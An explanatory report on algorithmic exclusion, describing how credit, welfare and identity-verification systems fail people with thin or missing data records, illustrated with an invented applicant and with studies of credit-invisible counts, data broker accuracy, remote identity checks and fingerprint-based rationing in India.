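# AI systems that disadvantage people with thin digital records

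## What a thin digital record is and how automated decisions use it

Lenders, welfare agencies, hospitals and online services use software to help decide who gets a loan, who gets help, and whether an applicant is who they claim to be. The software uses recorded data such as loan histories, medical claims, addresses and phone numbers. Some people leave few such records because they are offline, have no bank account or identity papers, are old, have just arrived in a country, or use mostly cash. A person has a *thin record* when a system's sources hold too little recent data about them for the system to assess them well. Whether a record is thin depends on the system, since someone can have forty years of tax returns and nothing at a credit bureau, a company that collects borrowing histories and sells them to lenders.

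Norma, an invented example, is 74 and rents a flat in an American city. She paid off her last loan, for a car, in 2018 and has no credit card. She pays for rent and groceries in cash. She moved eight months ago, and her prepaid phone has a number she got in the spring. In the autumn she makes three applications.

She asks a lender for $3,000 for dental work. One of the national credit bureaus still has the old car loan on file, but she has an *unscored record*, meaning one too short or too old for a scoring model to produce a score. If none of the bureaus had a file on her, she would be *credit invisible*. Under its rules, the lender turns away applicants without a score. Her decades of paying rent on time do not help her. The MIT economist Catherine Tucker notes in *Artificial intelligence and algorithmic exclusion* (2025) that American credit scores have traditionally included mortgage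 payments but not rent. Lenders that do consider rent, bank cash flow or phone use call it *alternative data*, meaning data from outside the traditional credit or government files.

Next she applies to a county scheme that sends home help to older residents. Software ranks applicants by need, which it predicts from two years of medical claims. Norma's hips are bad, but she has seen a doctor only once in that time, so she ranks near the bottom of the list.

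To contest the ranking, Norma must open an online account, which requires *identity proofing*, the initial check that an applicant is who they say they are. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Choong and colleagues, 2025), the US standard, describes this as the applicant giving evidence to a service, which can then vouch for the identity at a stated level of assurance. (*Authentication* is the later check that the same person has returned.) The service compares Norma's details with commercial files, finds a new phone number and no link between her and her address, and flags the application.

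### From records to a decision

Each of these decisions involved finding the person's records, matching them, computing a score, applying a cut-off, and acting on the result. A thin record can harm the person at any of these stages.

How often the search finds anything depends on the system's *coverage*, the share of the people it should serve who appear in its data. The system must then match what it finds to the right person. Where files share no identity number, firms match them on a "key", a detail that should be the same in every file. Tucker (2023) argues in *Algorithmic exclusion* that each of the usual keys is likely to fail more often for people with less money. The poorest American households move often, sometimes in and out of shelters, so their addresses go out of date. Almost 35 million US phone numbers pass to new owners each year, and a number can lead to a stranger's file.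 The evidence on names is weaker, and Tucker treats it as an anecdote. Researchers studying credit markets mentioned at conferences that loans to Black borrowers had more misspellings and blank address fields, which made the files harder to merge. A record can therefore be thin even when the data exist, if firms cannot join the files that hold them.

Data brokers, firms that compile and sell profiles of people, fail to match people to their data more often than the industry's reputation would suggest. Tucker describes a study in which she, Nico Neumann and Timothy Whitfield recruited 35,000 panellists and asked 14 brokers for the age and gender behind each panellist's browser cookie. The broker with the most predictions had them for 14,342 panellists, and eight brokers had them for fewer than 600. But cookies are harder to match than the name and birth date on a loan form, so these figures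 are a poor guide to credit files.

A model then turns the matched records into a score, such as a probability of default. It often predicts a *proxy*, a recorded quantity used in place of the one that matters, as when the county used medical claims in place of frailty. Where household income is not recorded, some welfare agencies use a *proxy means test*, a formula that predicts income or consumption from visible traits such as the roof or the family's assets.

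A credit score leads to a decision only once someone sets a cut-off. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) points out that fairness tests in credit usually start from the resulting yes-or-no classes, and so assess the model and the decision rule together. An auditor who finds too many refusals among people with short credit files therefore cannot tell from such a test alone whether to repair the model or move the cut-off.

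A cut-off can produce two kinds of error. *Exclusion error* is the share of people who qualify for help whom the system classes as not qualifying. *Inclusion error* is the share of people who do not qualify whom it classes as qualifying. Moving the cut-off reduces one error but increases the other, while better data can reduce both. If 200 people with scores qualify and the system turns away 50 of them, the exclusion error is 25 per cent. But the count has to include people who never got a score. If another 100 people qualify, have no score and get no help, the system has missed 150 out of 300, or 50 per cent, though an audit based only on the list of scores would still report 25 per cent.

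### Gaps in training and gaps in the applicant's file

Tucker uses the standard equation of social science, Y = Xβ + ε, to separate two meanings of "missing data." Y is the thing to predict, such as whether Norma will repay. X is the set of facts about her, β is the set of weights the model learned from other people, and ε is what remains unexplained. If the training data included few older borrowers who pay in cash, β will fit them poorly, and a complete file on Norma would not fix that. Speech recognition trained on too few women's voices works poorly for women for the same reason. The second kind of missing data is a blank X, which leaves no facts about Norma to apply the weights to, however good they are.

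The remedies also differ. More varied training data can improve β, but filling in a blank X requires a document, a phone call or another source of data about this applicant.

In practice the two kinds of gap interact. Developers often fill in their training data with measurements that won't be available when the model is in use, so the model is then applied to files with more gaps than the ones it was trained on. *Prediction with Missing Data* (2026) calls this a "missingness shift". *When Does Task-Aware Imputation Matter?* (Salvador, Sequeira and Cardoso, 2026) measured how much accuracy can be lost this way by hiding one share of the entries in training and a different share in testing, across 36 public datasets. Standard repairs, such as entering the column average or borrowing values from similar cases, kept about 70 per cent of the accuracy that the model reached on complete data. A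 method that learned to fill the gaps and make the prediction together kept 82 per cent, though it did slightly worse than the best standard repair when the test files had only a few more gaps than the training files. The researchers created the gaps artificially, so the 70 per cent figure can't be assumed to hold for lending or welfare.

A buyer needs to know what the vendor's test files looked like. In *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods*, Tsvetanova, Sperrin and colleagues (2025) used simulations and chest-surgery records to show that if a clinic will use a model on incomplete files, the model's developers must fill gaps the same way when they build it and when they test it. Several common combinations of gap-filling methods gave a biased estimate of how well the model would perform. Gaps also tend to vary with social position, as *The influence of missing data mechanisms and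 simple missing data handling techniques* (2025) notes, so an overall accuracy figure can hide who bears the errors.

### What a system can do with an absence

When a needed input is missing, a system can return no result, fill in a typical value, or count the absence against the person.

Returning no result seems to be common. According to Tucker, many working systems, including some at companies that credit bureaus own or work closely with, make no attempt to fill gaps in the data and just give no prediction. If the system declines on purpose and passes the case on, this is *abstention*, and it may be the best option. If nobody then reviews the case, the applicant drops out of the process. Burnham observes in *How algorithmic data deserts exclude consumers* that this exclusion is harder to detect than bias, because a biased score exists for people to challenge. That is true for applicants,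 but operators have no excuse for overlooking it, since software can log every missing input, as Tucker argues.

Having no result also means that some default applies, and the default can be surprising. Anja Lambrecht and Tucker bought Google search ads against 865 combinations of first and last names typical of Black or white Americans. The platform shows a new ad freely until it has enough responses to rate it. Searches for the Black names were rarer, so the trial period lasted longer and the ads stayed up longer, which is harmful if the ad offers a criminal-record check. The thin data here concerned names rather than individuals, but a lender that refuses applicants when it has too little data on them has also chosen a default.

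*Imputation* means filling in a missing value with an estimate. The simplest version enters the average, which Tsvetanova and colleagues note ignores the differences between people. Suppose a need score is the mean of two measures, each running from 0 to 100, and a programme serves everyone above 80. Norma would score 90 on both. If the second is blank and the software enters the typical value of 50, her score is 70 and she does not qualify. For yes-or-no items, the usual fill-in is the most common answer. In medicine this is often "no", so a patient whose illness was never recorded is treated as not having it. More elaborate methods estimate the missing value from the person's other data. But Tucker objects that these methods need other data to work from, and some applicants have no row in the dataset at all.

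The example shows a more general effect, the *pull towards the average*, in which a prediction made from weak data tends to be closer to the group average than the truth is. It happens even without an explicit fill-in, because a model built to keep its errors small will predict close to the average for someone it has little data about. Whether this hurts the person depends on where the cut-off is. A scheme for the neediest tenth of applicants has a cut-off far from the average, so the pull excludes people like Norma. A lender that approves nearly everyone would approve an average applicant, so the pull may lead it to accept some poor risks.

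Some rules deliberately count a missing record against a person. Fraudsters invent people by combining real and false details, and these synthetic identities tend to have short histories. *How to Spot a Synthetic*, a Federal Reserve toolkit from FedPayments Improvement, therefore suggests a closer look when a credit file is much shorter than the applicant's age would imply, or when a phone number or email address dates from the past six to twelve months, as Norma's phone number does. The toolkit also warns that judging by file length alone could deny credit to legitimate customers, and it recommends looking at several signs together. Combining signs helps less than it might, because a recent move, a new phone and a short file often have a single innocent cause.

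Norma's three applications came out like this:

| Decision | What is missing | What the system does | How the absence reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan | Recent borrowing | Returns no score, and the lender refuses | High risk |
| Home help | Visits to a doctor | Takes low spending as good health | Low need |
| Identity check | A phone and address with a past | Counts the gap against her | Suspicion |

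The home-help case is the easiest to overlook. Her claims total is accurate, so no field is blank and no missing-data routine runs.

### Where the idea came from

Legal debate about large datasets in the early 2010s mostly concerned the privacy of the people in them, but *Big Data and Its Exclusions* (Lerman, 2013) focuses on the people left out. It compares two invented Americans. One is a thirty-year-old office worker in Manhattan whose phone, loyalty cards and toll transponder produce data all day. The other lives in Camden, New Jersey, works part-time in a restaurant for cash, has no phone or car, and goes online only at the public library. Lerman argued that datasets omit people like the Camden man because of poverty, geography or way of life, and not at random, disputing big data enthusiasts' claim that errors cancel out in a large enough dataset.

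Lerman worried that shops would never open in the neighbourhoods of people with light data footprints, and that planners would design public programmes without them. He proposed a legal principle of "data antisubordination", under which the state could not treat people worse for having a light data footprint when it allocates public goods. He also wrote of a right not to be forgotten. He did not want a law forcing anyone to collect everybody's data, which he thought would be strange. The essay is an argument without measurements, and it mostly concerns plans for whole groups. Norma's difficulty is narrower because the software needs her own data to decide her case.

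Tucker calls this difficulty *algorithmic exclusion*. Her 2023 paper used the term for cases where an algorithm cannot make a prediction about someone because it lacks data on them. In the December 2025 version, a policy proposal for the Hamilton Project at the Brookings Institution, she defines it as failure or harm arising from insufficient input data, and asks lawmakers to name it alongside bias. The newer definition is more useful because it covers bad predictions as well as absent ones. She compares the problem to a GPS device in a tunnel. The map is as accurate as before, but the device no longer receives the car's position, so it cannot tell the driver which lane to take. Unlike the driver, who can see the tunnel, Norma may never learn that her file was the problem.

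*This Whole Thing Smacks of Gender* (Albert and Delano, 2021) used the phrase earlier, about bathroom scales that estimate body fat. The scales pass a small current through the body and put the result into a formula that requires a binary sex. Kendra Albert is nonbinary, and when Maggie Delano switched the gender on Albert's profile, the reading fell by ten percentage points. They had no way to tell which reading was more accurate. The exclusion here is in the training data, because the formula comes from studies of other people and nobody knows how well it works for people those studies left out.

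A year later, Albert and Delano (2022) argued in *Algorithmic Exclusion* that including everyone should not necessarily be the goal, and that whether it should be depends on who benefits from the technology. An audit of a child-protection model by the organisation Eticas, reported in *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026), supports their argument. It found that children with a relative who had passed through the agency were almost nine times more likely to get a high-risk prediction. Some of that difference may reflect real risk, but it also means that one contact with the agency, justified or not, raises the scores of a whole family, so a family with no record there is better off.

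Tucker accepts much of this. She limits her proposal to predictions that improve a person's welfare, and cites the Palantir case-management system that US immigration officers use to find undocumented people as a counter-example. She also exempts people who choose to leave no data. The main remaining difference is that Tucker starts by assuming that a prediction helps the person it concerns and then makes exceptions, while Albert and Delano first ask whether it does. Their approach seems safer for someone building a system, because data rarely stay with one user. The phone and address history that would get Norma through an identity check would also help a debt collector find her.

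## Counting the people missing from the data

The county that ranked Norma for home help can't use its own database to count the frail residents who never got into it. It has to compare the database with a list or head count that someone else made, a comparison called a *coverage audit*.

### How to run a coverage audit

1. Write down whom the system should serve, and find an outside source on that population. A list of names, such as a voter roll or a housing register, is best. A census count will do if there is no list, but then the auditor can only subtract one total from another.
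2. Look for each person on the list in the system's data, using only the details that the live system would have. Hold back at least one fact from the list, such as the date of birth, and use it to check the answers.
3. Sort the people into five groups: no record, too little in the record, too old a record, a wrong record, and a usable one. The limits for "too little" and "too old" should be the points at which this particular system stops giving a result or starts making too many mistakes.
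4. Work out the shares by age, income, ethnicity and place. Divide by everyone on the outside list, including the people who had no match.

The first step, getting a list of older residents, is the easiest to get wrong. If the county took its list from doctors' registers, it would miss the people who don't see doctors, which is the gap it wants to measure. Every outside source leaves some people out. Voter rolls omit non-citizens, for example, and online surveys omit people who are offline. The county needs a source whose gap differs from the one it is measuring.

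The five groups need different remedies, and Norma falls into a different group in each of her three applications. Her credit file is too old, her medical claims contain too little information, and the commercial files behind the identity check contain errors about her. A home visit would make up for the missing claims but would not fix the credit file.

An audit can start with a sample of just 400 people from each group, which gives a margin of error of at most about five percentage points either way on any percentage estimated for that group. Sampling equal numbers from each group makes comparisons between groups more precise, but the auditor must then weight the groups by their real sizes to get an overall figure.

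### The corrected count of credit invisible Americans

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US regulator for consumer lending, reported in 2015 that 11.0 per cent of American adults, or about 26 million people, were credit invisible in December 2010. People still quote that estimate, but Kambara and Luce (2025) lowered it to 5.8 per cent, or 13.5 million, in *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate*.

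The CFPB had no list of names to match, so it estimated the share of adults who are credit invisible by subtraction. It used the number of adults in the census, N, and an anonymous sample of files from one of the national credit bureaus. If r files remain after cleaning and each represents m people, the credit invisible share is (N − m × r) / N. The old sample held one file in 48, so m was 48. The new one holds 2 per cent of files, so m is 50.

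This method counts people as having no credit file if the sample leaves their file out. The CFPB found after publication that its old sample had left out every file containing only deferred student loans, only debts in collection, or only closed accounts. Norma's file contains one closed car loan, so the 2015 method would have counted someone in her position as having no file. It would have done the same with a person whose only entry was an unpaid bill reported by a debt collector, even though lenders can see that person's file.

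A smaller mistake in the 2015 count worked in the opposite direction. Files that contained only inquiries, the entries a bureau makes when a lender asks about someone, were treated as credit records even though they show no history of borrowing. Removing them raised the credit invisible share from 11.0 to 12.0 per cent, and the new sample then lowered it to 5.8 per cent.

| Share of US adults (%) | 2010, first estimate | 2010, corrected | 2020 |
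|---|---|---|---|
| No record (credit invisible) | 11.0 | 5.8 | 2.7 |
| Unscored: too old ("stale") | 4.1 | 7.6 | 5.9 |
| Unscored: too little ("insufficient") | 4.2 | 5.1 | 3.9 |
| Scored | 80.7 | 81.6 | 87.5 |

The first estimate of the unscored share was 8.3 per cent, the sum of the two middle rows. The report's summary instead compares the corrected 12.7 per cent with 7.4 per cent, which is only an intermediate result from the old sample without the inquiry-only files.

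The correction hardly changed the estimated number of people without a score in 2010, which fell from about 45 million to about 43 million. It mostly moved people from the group with no credit record to the group with an unscored one. The distinction doesn't matter to an applicant whose lender turns away everyone without a score, but it matters a great deal to anyone planning a remedy. In 2020, about 7.0 million adults had no credit record and about 25 million had an unscored one, so a scheme designed only for people with no record would miss more than three-quarters of those without a score. The older figure of 26 million people with no record was too high even for 2010.

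The newer figure of 7.0 million is also less precise than its decimal point suggests, because it is a small difference between two very large numbers, 258 million adults and about 251 million files. If one file in a hundred were an undetected duplicate, the true number of credit invisible people would be about 9.5 million. Duplicates occur because a bureau sometimes fails to connect part of a person's history to their main file. To remove these fragments, the CFPB drops every file that disappears within the next four years, assuming the bureau has merged it with another. Some of those files may have been the only one a person had, and dropping them would inflate the estimate.

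Whether a file counts as scored depends on one commercial scoring model, and a different model might score some of the files this one can't. The CFPB has not yet broken the corrected figures down by age, ethnicity or place, and its breakdowns from 2015 to 2018 predate the correction. A survey by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the agency that insures US bank deposits, is a rough substitute. It found that 28.6 per cent of Black households and 11.2 per cent of white households had no mainstream credit, such as a credit card or bank loan, in 2023 (FDIC, 2024).

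### Checking Experian against the voter roll

An auditor with a list of names can also check whether the records are right. Kaplan, Mislove and Sapieżyński checked Experian's records this way in *Measuring Biases in a Data Broker's Coverage*. Experian is both a national credit bureau and a data broker, and until April 2021 it ran a web page where marketers could upload names and addresses and buy more facts about those people.

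The researchers selected 35,720 active voters from North Carolina's public roll, 8,930 from each of four ethnic groups, with the same spread of ages in each group. They uploaded the voters' names and home addresses, paid about $518 for their ages, and compared those ages with the ones on the roll. They counted a match only if Experian graded it as a match to the person, rather than just to the household or area.

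| Voters | No match (%) | Match, wrong age (%) | Match, correct age (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 18 | 17 | 64 |
| Black | 21 | 20 | 59 |
| Asian | 22 | 23 | 55 |
| Hispanic | 27 | 23 | 51 |

Experian had a record for 73 per cent of Hispanic voters, but it had the right age, to within a year, for only 51 per cent. An audit that checked only for a record would have reported the higher figure. When Kaplan and colleagues used a looser definition of a match, coverage rose for every group, but the differences between the groups remained.

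Experian's accuracy varied with both age and neighbourhood within each ethnic group. It had the correct age for 32 per cent of Hispanic voters under 26 and 65 per cent of those over 54. It had the correct age for 45 per cent of Hispanic voters in the poorest fifth of postal areas, compared with 67 per cent of white voters in the richest fifth. The researchers did not know individual incomes, so they used the poverty rate of the area, which probably makes the effect of being poor harder to see.

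To separate these factors, they fitted a model that predicts whether a voter's record will be missing or wrong. In the model, a white man has a 40 per cent chance of having such a record, and a Hispanic man of the same age in a similar area has a chance of about 55 per cent. The probability is a little over a third higher for the Hispanic man, which is still a large gap. They write that he was 82.6 per cent more likely to have such a record, but this overstates the result because 82.6 per cent is the increase in the odds, not the probability. The model is much weaker at picking out individuals. Given one voter with a good record and one without, it ranks them correctly 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. An operator can therefore use a breakdown by group to decide where to look for thin records, but the system still has to check each file.

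The sample gave all four groups the same weight, so the percentages are not rates for North Carolina as a whole. Across the sample, 22 per cent of voters had no match. The same group rates would give 20 per cent in a county that was 60 per cent white, 20 per cent Black, 15 per cent Hispanic and 5 per cent Asian. Everyone in the study was already on one official list. People who have never registered to vote may well be harder to find, though the study can't confirm this.

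The larger limitation is that the audit covered one marketing service in one state in 2021. The law requires Experian to keep its marketing database apart from the files it uses for credit, housing and employment decisions, so the results don't carry over to credit reports. They may be more relevant to identity checks, for which firms are allowed to use marketing data. The researchers suspected that Experian's identity service drew on the same source but had no access to that service.

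The researchers also tried Equifax, a rival bureau that offers similar services, but it refused them access once they explained what they were doing. They feared that a similar test of credit files would break the law, which restricts the purposes for which anyone may obtain them. It is therefore hard for outsiders to audit the records that matter most. A lender or agency that buys such data can do so more easily, because it can make a coverage audit a condition of the contract.

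### Whether another data broker would do better

The three Experian auditors later worked with Nico Neumann and Catherine Tucker on a wider study, *Data Deserts and Black Boxes* (2024), which covered 15 brokers in five field tests. According to Sapiezynski (2024), brokers were more likely to have profiles of people who had higher incomes or lived in affluent areas, and those profiles were more likely to be accurate. Differences between brokers, including their methods, explained almost none of the variation in accuracy, so a buyer who sees figures like Experian's may gain little accuracy by changing suppliers. Those differences did help to explain who had a profile at all, partly because brokers have different partners and so reach different people.

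Changing brokers might therefore fill some gaps, but there is little reason to expect the new records to be more accurate. The team links successful profiling to how much time people spend online and how many devices they own, and calls the resulting lack of data about poorer people a "data desert". This is plausible, but time online and income are correlated, and field tests of this kind can't fully separate them. The effects of occupation, ethnicity, gender and household type also varied by country, and between online and offline data, so a buyer elsewhere can't assume the results apply there.

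Brokers that profile more people can also be less accurate. The cookie test that Tucker described comes from an earlier project, *How Effective Is Third-Party Consumer Profiling And Audience Delivery?* (Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield, 2019). According to slides by Neumann and Tucker, also titled *Data Deserts and Black Boxes*, the broker with the most predictions identified gender correctly 42.4 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The best broker reached 62.7 per cent, on about a third as many people. For age, the brokers' accuracy ranged from 15.6 to 36.7 per cent, compared with 18 per cent by chance. Buyers therefore need to know a vendor's accuracy as well as how many people it covers.

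### Thin in one source and full in another

Young people had the thinnest records in Experian's data, but in data from phones and the internet, older people often do. The surveys *Banking* (Federal Reserve, 2026) and *Americans' Use of Mobile Devices in 2026* (Pew Research Center, 2026) allow a comparison, together with the FDIC's figures and Pew's companion data on internet use.

| Share of US adults or households | Younger | Older | Source |
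|---|---|---|---|
| Experian finds a match (white voters) | 65% (18–25) | nearly 90% (from about 37) | Kaplan and colleagues |
| Has a bank account, or a partner who does | 88% (18–29) | 98% (60 and over) | Federal Reserve |
| Banks mainly by mobile phone | 75% (25–34) | 19% (65 and over) | FDIC |
| Owns a smartphone | 97% (18–29) | 79% (65 and over) | Pew Research Center |
| Uses the internet | 99% (18–29) | 89% (65 and over) | Pew Research Center |
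| Has broadband at home | 74% (18–29) | 71% (65 and over) | Pew Research Center |

A system that relies on phone data therefore tends to have less data on older people, and one that relies on a broker's name-and-address files tends to have less on the young. Broadband is a partial exception. Older people are less likely to subscribe than the middle-aged, 83 per cent of whom do, but their rate is close to that of the youngest adults, many of whom go online only by phone. Individuals can also differ widely from the average for their age. At 74, Norma would normally be easy for a broker to find, but she has just moved and changed her number.

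Income differs from age in that poorer people have thinner records in almost every source. Among adults in households with less than $30,000 a year, 80 per cent have a smartphone and 57 per cent have home broadband, compared with 98 and 92 per cent in households with $100,000 or more. The Federal Reserve found that 21 per cent of adults with a family income below $25,000 had no bank account, compared with 1 per cent of those with $100,000 or more. An operator can often fill a gap in one age group by adding a source that records that group well, but such a source is much harder to find for poor people.

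### People without bank accounts, internet access or identity papers

Published counts of unbanked and offline people can give an auditor a first idea of how many people a data source will miss. These counts need careful reading, mainly because of whom they include.

The FDIC found that 4.2 per cent of US households, or 5.6 million, were unbanked in June 2023, and the Federal Reserve found that 6 per cent of adults were unbanked in 2025. Because the surveys count different units, the higher figure does not indicate a rise, and the Federal Reserve's own rate has been steady since 2021. The FDIC treats a household as banked if anyone in it has an account, and the Federal Reserve counts an adult as banked if their spouse or partner has one. A woman whose husband has always held the account therefore counts as banked in both surveys, but may have no banking record of her own when he dies. The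 Federal Reserve also runs its survey online, so it may miss some of the people with the fewest records.

Unbanked rates differ widely between groups. In the FDIC's survey, 10.6 per cent of Black households, 9.5 per cent of Hispanic households and 12.2 per cent of American Indian or Alaska Native households were unbanked, against 1.9 per cent of white households. Income explains only part of this. Among households earning between $50,000 and $75,000, the rate was 3.5 per cent for Black households and 0.8 per cent for white ones. Single parents (12.3 per cent) and working-age people with a disability (11.2 per cent) also had high rates. Two-thirds of unbanked households used neither prepaid cards nor payment apps. These cash-only households, 2.8 per cent of all households, are the least likely to leave any record of what they earn and spend.

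Worldwide, 2.2 billion people were offline in 2025, according to *Year in review 2025* from the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency. Biometric Update's *New World Bank data shows 800M people worldwide still lack legal identity* reports a World Bank estimate that about 800 million people have no official proof of identity, down from 850 million in 2021 and more than a billion in 2017. It also reports that close to 3 billion people still lack access to digital identity systems.

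The 800 million people without identification include many children. In the previous edition of the World Bank's *ID4D Global Dataset*, more than half of those without identification were children with unregistered births. The total is therefore compatible with another World Bank finding, reported in Biometric Update's *Major financial inclusion progress made since 2011, World Bank says*, that 95 per cent of adults in low- and middle-income countries have identification. An auditor of a child benefit should expect far more undocumented people than an auditor of a pension would. The expected number also depends on location, since most undocumented people live in poorer countries in sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia.

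In low-income countries, 46 per cent of adults without identification told World Bank surveyors they lacked the documents needed to get it. Distance (44 per cent) and cost (40 per cent) were nearly as common. At least 90 of the 175 countries in the data require a birth certificate from everyone who registers, so people who never got one as infants can still lack identification as adults. This can keep them out of other records too. Banks in 65 of the 73 countries with data require the national identity card to open an account, and nearly 40 per cent of people without identification reported trouble getting a SIM card or phone service. Many of the same people are therefore undocumented, unbanked and offline. Adding the three counts would count them more than once, and a system that searches three sources may still find nothing about them.

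## Checking identity when documents or data trails are missing

Norma can't open the online account she needs to contest her ranking for home help, because her phone number and address are too new for the identity service to confirm.

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, released the latest revision of its identity standard, SP 800-63-4, in July 2025, eight years after the previous one. Federal agencies must follow it, while counties and banks generally do so by choice or by contract. In the standard, Temoshok and colleagues divide identity proofing into three steps. The service first works out which single person the applicant claims to be. It then checks that the documents are genuine and the details correct, using the issuer's records or another credible source. Finally, it checks that the documents belong to the person presenting them. Norma failed the second step because of the check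 on her details, so a better face matcher would not have helped her. A woman who no longer looks like the photo on her card would pass the second step but fail the third.

### Five methods and the people they fail

For years, online services commonly checked people's identity with multiple-choice questions drawn from their credit files, such as which of four lenders financed a car or which of four streets the applicant once lived on. Someone with no file gets no questions and so can't pass the check. Norma would have to remember details of a loan she paid off eight years ago, and if the bureau had mixed her file with a stranger's, the service would mark her truthful answers wrong. The questions are also weak protection, because thieves can buy or look up many of the answers. Temoshok and colleagues bar providers from verifying identity this way but let them use such questions to look for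 fraud, so applicants with thin files may still face them.

Checking an applicant's details against the records of a data broker or phone company takes less effort from her. She types in her name, birth date, address and phone number, and the service asks the company whether they belong together. It may also text her a code to confirm that she has the phone. This fails people who have recently moved, share a phone, or use a prepaid phone that isn't registered in their name, as well as people whose records are wrong, as many were in the Experian audit. Temoshok and colleagues recommend also checking how long the phone account has existed and whether the number has just moved to another device. These checks are meant to detect hijacked phone numbers, but they also flag Norma.

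An applicant who fails an identity check may not find out why. Providers must stop unsuccessful applicants from working out which of their details were correct, since a thief could use that information to correct the wrong details in a stolen identity. An honest applicant who fails because of an outdated address therefore receives a refusal that does not mention the address.

In a document-and-selfie check, the applicant photographs an identity card with a phone. Software examines the card's layout and security features and compares any barcode with the printed text. The applicant then takes a selfie, and the software checks whether a live person is in front of the camera and whether the face matches the card. This can work for someone with no credit history, but it requires a card, a reasonably good phone, and enough light and skill to take clear pictures. Older people who have stopped driving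 may have only an expired licence, and the standard lets each provider decide whether to accept one.

A state register can be used to check a person's identity by fingerprint or face, without a card. The state records the person's fingerprints or face at enrolment, and a scanner later compares a new sample with the stored one and produces a similarity score. The operator sets the minimum score for a match, and a higher minimum stops more impostors but rejects more genuine people. Under the US standard, a system that compares an applicant with one claimed identity may wrongly accept at most 1 impostor in 10,000 and wrongly reject at most 1 genuine person in 100.

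Failure rates can be much higher than that average for some people. Years of manual work wear down the ridges on fingertips, and older skin is drier and less elastic, so the scanner gets a fainter print. Pension and food schemes serve many retired labourers, who have both problems. Their fingerprints will still be worn next month, so trying again may not help. The method cannot work at all for people who never enrolled, or whose identity number is not linked to their benefit record.

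An in-person check lets a trained official compare a person's face with their document and ask about anything that doesn't match. This works for many people whom automated methods fail, if they can travel to an office during opening hours. But if officials can accept only documents on a fixed list, they will turn away the same people the software rejects.

### How small failure rates add up

A check with several steps rejects more people than any one of its steps would alone. If three steps each pass 95 per cent of genuine applicants, and failing one does not affect the chance of failing another, about 86 per cent pass all three (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95). If each step passes 80 per cent, only about 51 per cent pass all three. Repeating a check also increases the number of people who fail. If a monthly check fails 2 per cent of people at random, about 22 per cent will fail at least once in a year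 (1 − 0.98¹²).

In practice, failures are rarely independent. Norma's move, for example, makes her likely to fail both the address match and the phone match. If exactly the same people failed all three 95 per cent steps, the total failure rate would be only 5 per cent. If the same people failed the monthly check every time, only 2 per cent would fail in the year, but they would go without for all twelve months. An operator that counts only failed transactions can't tell whether a few people are failing repeatedly or many are failing once, so it needs to count failures per person, including people who gave up partway through.

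### The GSA's test of document-and-selfie checks

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs shared services for US federal agencies, tested how often remote identity checks reject genuine people. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) reports the results for 3,991 people who took part between August 2023 and April 2024. Participants used their own phones to photograph their identity card and take a selfie for each of five commercial products, in random order. The team reviewed the transactions by hand to exclude fraudulent ones, and gave the products code names.

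| Product | Genuine people rejected (%) | Range the study treats as equitable (%) | Groups outside the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marmot | 10.5 | 6.0–15.0 | None |
| Badger | 14.3 | 6.4–22.2 | None |
| Wombat | 14.6 | 9.7–19.5 | Asian American and Pacific Islander (fewer rejections) |
| Dingo | 15.8 | 10.3–21.3 | Black; darker skin tones (more rejections) |
| Hedgehog | 53.1 | 44.9–61.3 | None |

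The researchers calculated each range by resampling the participants many times to see how far a group's rate might differ from the average by chance. A rate outside the range is good evidence of unequal treatment, but a rate inside it is only weak evidence of equal treatment. Badger could have rejected 7 per cent of one group and 22 per cent of another and still passed. Hedgehog passed even though it rejected more than half of all participants. A buyer therefore needs to limit both the rejection rate for each group and the differences between groups, and to require a test with enough people in each group to measure both.

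Each product's results stayed within its range for every age group, but the oldest group included everyone aged 51 and over. Because that group combines people of 52 with people of 85, its results offer little reassurance about how well the products work for someone like Norma.

The true failure rates could be higher or lower than those in the table. Fatima and colleagues left out people who abandoned the study, who may have been less comfortable with the technology. Everyone in the results also had an identity card and a phone, so the rates don't include people who can't start the process. But failures could be less common in a live service, which might let people who failed take a better picture, whereas participants never learned whether they had passed. The study also didn't report how well the products caught fraud, so a low rejection rate doesn't show that a product can tell real users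 from impostors.

Fatima and colleagues defend the selfie check's error rate of about 10 per cent by comparing it with the alternatives of a trip to an office or a check of name, birth date and Social Security number, which thieves can defeat more easily. That is a reasonable argument for offering the selfie check, but not for making it the only option.

The US standard wouldn't necessarily bring the rate down. It allows document-checking software to wrongly reject up to 10 per cent of genuine documents, and a face matcher up to 1 per cent of genuine faces. A service that barely met both limits would pass about 89 per cent of genuine applicants (0.90 × 0.99), which is close to Marmot's result. The standard also limits a biometric system's error rate for any demographic group to no more than 25 per cent worse than its overall rate, but this limit doesn't cover the document check.

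GSA planned to find out which step caused the most rejections and whether people with newer phones passed more often. If poor cameras are the main cause, public kiosks would help more than new face-matching software.

### Fingerprints for food rations in Jharkhand

The best evidence on how stricter identity checks affect a welfare programme comes from Jharkhand, a poor state in eastern India. Licensed dealers there sell subsidised grain to households with ration cards. The state began requiring a fingerprint match against Aadhaar, the national identity system, which holds fingerprints, iris scans and a photograph for each ID number.

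The government had a serious reason for the check. A dealer who kept the records by hand could enter sales to people who had died or never existed, and sell the grain elsewhere. Poor households go without when grain is stolen, so a lax check can harm them too.

Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2020), in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, worked with the state to introduce the requirement as a randomised experiment covering about 15 million beneficiaries. A lottery assigned 87 of 132 sub-districts to get the fingerprint machines early, while the other 45 kept the old procedure for longer. The researchers measured *leakage*, the difference between the amount of grain the state sent out and the amount households reported receiving in a survey.

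The fingerprint requirement alone did not reduce leakage. The average household received about as much as before, though collecting benefits took slightly more time and money. But households that had not previously linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card lost about 10 per cent of the value of their benefits. Because most households had linked one, this loss barely affected the overall average.

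Leakage can continue because a fingerprint proves who came to the shop but not how much grain they took home. A dealer can scan a genuine customer, record 25 kilos and hand over 22. The state also kept sending the same amount of grain whatever the machines recorded.

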